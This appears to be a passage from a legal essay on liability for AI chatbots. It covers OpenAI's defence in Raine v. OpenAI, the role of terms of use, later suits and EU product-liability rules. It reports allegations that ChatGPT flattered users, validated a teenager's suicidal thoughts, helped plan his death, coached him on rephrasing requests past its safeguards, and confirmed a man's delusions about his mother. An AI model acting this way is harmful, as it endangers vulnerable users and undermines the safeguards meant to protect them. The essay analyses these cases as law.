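### OpenAI's defence in Raine v. OpenAI

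Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached users about two weeks after he died, so it can't have played a part.

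In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that his "misuse" of the product was the cause, to the extent that there was one. OpenAI pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbade anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. It added that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that his parents had quoted the conversations without the necessary context. It gave the court transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check which account is fairer.

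The argument about Adam's earlier risk factors is about cause. If he would have died anyway, OpenAI did not cause his death, however harmful ChatGPT's responses were. But if the conversations made the difference, his history doesn't excuse the company, because defendants in American injury cases generally can't escape liability on the grounds that the victim was unusually vulnerable.

The referrals are probably OpenAI's best evidence that it took care, because they show that it had built a safeguard that worked many times. But they also suggest that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and that the conversations continued. A pub landlord who tells a customer a hundred times to go home but keeps serving him has a weaker defence than one who says it once and stops serving. Whether this comparison is fair to OpenAI depends on what ChatGPT wrote after each referral.

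Misuse is a hard defence to prove in a California claim over a defective product. The defendant has to show that the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it was therefore the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms of use make this harder because they forbid using its product for self-harm, so the company had evidently thought of the possibility. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning also suggests that it could have foreseen such use, but it published the estimate six months after Adam died, so the estimate doesn't prove what the company knew at the time.

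### When terms of use can shift responsibility

Terms of use can warn people about a danger, forbid certain uses or limit what the company has to pay. A limit on payment doesn't change who deserves blame. If Ana's adviser had made her sign a promise never to sue him, he would be just as much to blame.

Warning people about a danger can matter a great deal, but only if they take the warning in. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms before she opened her accounts, so a warning there would not have helped her. Kuhl let the claim go ahead because K.G.M. was not asking for a warning in the small print. Her expert said that warnings should be large and prominent, and Meta did not dispute that neither she nor her mother had ever seen one. Her mother learned of the dangers from a television programme and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she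 known about them earlier. A company that knows hardly anyone reads its terms therefore can't assume that its users know what is in them.

Breaking a rule counts against a user if the rule guards against the harm that occurred and the user could reasonably have been expected to follow it. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm guards against the relevant harm, but users usually can't reasonably be expected to follow it. Most people who break it are in a crisis that weakens their judgment and control, and few would recover because of a term in a contract. A company with such a rule therefore still needs other ways to protect them.

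The rule about parental permission is more reasonable, since parents can supervise a child who uses ChatGPT. But it protects children only if somebody checks that a parent has agreed. If a company knows that many teenagers use its product and still lets anyone open an account by typing in a date of birth, it has made parents responsible for supervision without telling them. California law also lets minors cancel most contracts they make, on the view that they can't yet judge what they are agreeing to. It would be odd to treat a 16-year-old as morally bound by terms he could legally cancel.

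Getting round a safeguard is the strongest kind of breach, because it usually takes both knowledge and effort. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that courts should consider whether a user "repeatedly and deliberately defeats meaningful safeguards". This is fair to companies, which can't stop every determined adult. But a safeguard is hardly "meaningful" if a distressed teenager can get past it by rephrasing his question. Adam's parents also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how he could present such requests, and if that is true, the company can hardly hold him responsible for getting round the safeguard.

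Terms of use shift most responsibility to a healthy adult who has seen a specific rule, understands the danger behind it and deliberately breaks it. They shift very little to a child or someone in crisis.

Ben is somewhere in between. Under OpenAI's terms, users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. A similar term on Ben's chatbot would have required the second opinion he failed to get, and he could easily have complied, since he was well and had three weeks. If he never read the term, however, it adds little to the case against him, because he should have known anyway to get a second opinion with £10,000 at stake.

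### The coordinated suits in San Francisco

California has brought many of the suits over ChatGPT before one court. According to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, JCCP 5431 combines cases alleging that GPT-4o is a defective product from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties. The Superior Court in San Francisco handles the steps before trial together because the cases share questions of law and fact. Coordination does not decide liability, so each plaintiff still has to prove his or her own harm and what caused it, and OpenAI can still argue that a particular user was at fault.

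In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. When that report appeared on 1 December, it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

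The attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also sued OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their accusations resemble those Meta had just settled. Suits by states largely avoid the question of what each user did wrong. If a state proves that a company misled the public, the company can't reduce a fine by showing that Ben should have asked an accountant.

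### Victims who never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's delusions for months, including the belief that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him. His estate has also sued OpenAI.

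Adams had accepted no terms of use, and she never saw the conversations, so she could not have noticed any flattery in them. The scam analogy adds nothing to her case because she was clearly blameless without it. The dispute is about how to divide responsibility between her son, Soelberg, and the companies. In the suit by Soelberg's own estate, the question is how far the same conduct should reduce what the estate can recover. If he was psychotic, he may deserve little moral blame in either case, but mental illness often reduces legal responsibility less than it reduces moral blame.

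Under California's unusual rule, each defendant may have to pay for all of the economic loss, such as medical bills and lost income, but only for the part of the other losses, such as the loss of a mother's company, that matches its share of the fault. Suppose a jury put 60% of the fault on Soelberg and 40% on OpenAI, and valued the economic loss at $1 million and the other losses at $5 million. OpenAI could have to pay $1 million plus 40% of $5 million. That comes to $3 million, which is half of the total, even though OpenAI had only 40% of the fault.

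Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The family of one of them has sued OpenAI, alleging that the accused student had discussed his plans with ChatGPT and that the company failed to recognise the danger. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage a crime.

If that is true, the case has little to do with persuasion. Adams's estate claims that ChatGPT strengthened a false belief that gave Soelberg a motive, whereas someone who already intends to kill and asks for facts is more like Fannie, who understood what she was doing. OpenAI's responsibility would then depend mostly on whether it had enough warning to intervene. A California court held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But a therapist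 has a few dozen patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. A duty to report every alarming conversation would expose many harmless people, such as crime novelists, to the police, so the duty should probably cover only specific and credible threats.

### What a court might award Ben

Suppose that Ben sues, and that the company owed him a duty of care and broke it. A court would begin with how much of the loss the praise had caused. If Ben would have put £4,000 into the venture anyway, the praise cost him only £6,000. The court would then reduce that by his share of the fault, so if he was 30% to blame he would recover

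£6,000 × (1 − 0.30) = £4,200.

Doubts about what caused Ben's harm and doubts about his own conduct therefore reduce his award separately. A company can gain by arguing both points, and OpenAI argued both in the *Raine* case.

If the praise caused the whole £10,000 loss, his award depends on his share of the fault and on where he sues. The rules differ among American states.

| Rule | Ben 30% at fault | Ben 50% at fault | Ben 60% at fault |
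|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce by his share, as in California | £7,000 | £5,000 | £4,000 |
| The same, but nothing if he has more than half of the fault | £7,000 | £5,000 | £0 |
| The same, but nothing if he has half or more | £7,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Nothing if he has any fault | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The award also depends on the verdict form. If jurors thought Ben was 30% at fault but had a form like the one in K.G.M.'s case, with lines only for the defendants, he would recover the full £10,000. His conduct is the same throughout the table, so we could infer little about his blame from the award without also knowing the rule and the form.

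Ben has a further problem because he lost only money, whereas K.G.M. claimed for damage to her health. Courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, partly because one mistake can cost a vast number of people money. He would probably have to rely on negligent misstatement, as the customer did in the Air Canada case.

### California's AB 316

A company might also try to blame the chatbot, as Air Canada seemed to do. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously.

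AB 316 answers part of Matthias's worry about a responsibility gap, but it does not make the company automatically liable. The defendant may still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In Ben's case, the company could not blame the chatbot, but it could still argue that Ben should have asked an accountant. The law also can't stop jurors from shifting blame from the chatbot to the user, as some mock jurors did.

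### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive treats the victim's fault differently from other people's. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage. The directive sets no percentages, so the reduction will depend largely on national law. One example it gives is a victim who negligently fails to install an update that the manufacturer supplied. Chatbot users rarely have to install updates, because the software runs on the company's computers and the company updates it there.

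If a third person's act contributed to the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of it from that person. In a case like Suzanne Adams's, a manufacturer liable under the directive could not reduce her estate's compensation because of her son's 60% share.

Manufacturers also can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, so caps on liability in terms of use wouldn't apply to these claims. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse. If a company answered a European claim as OpenAI answered the Raines, it would therefore have to show more than a breach of its terms. It could argue that the user was at fault, but a court would still have to decide whether someone in the user's condition could have acted otherwise.

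The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user could claim if a defective chatbot caused their psychosis. It also covers damage to property and the loss of some data, but not purely financial loss. Ben therefore could not recover his £10,000 under the directive, even if the chatbot was defective and he had done nothing wrong.
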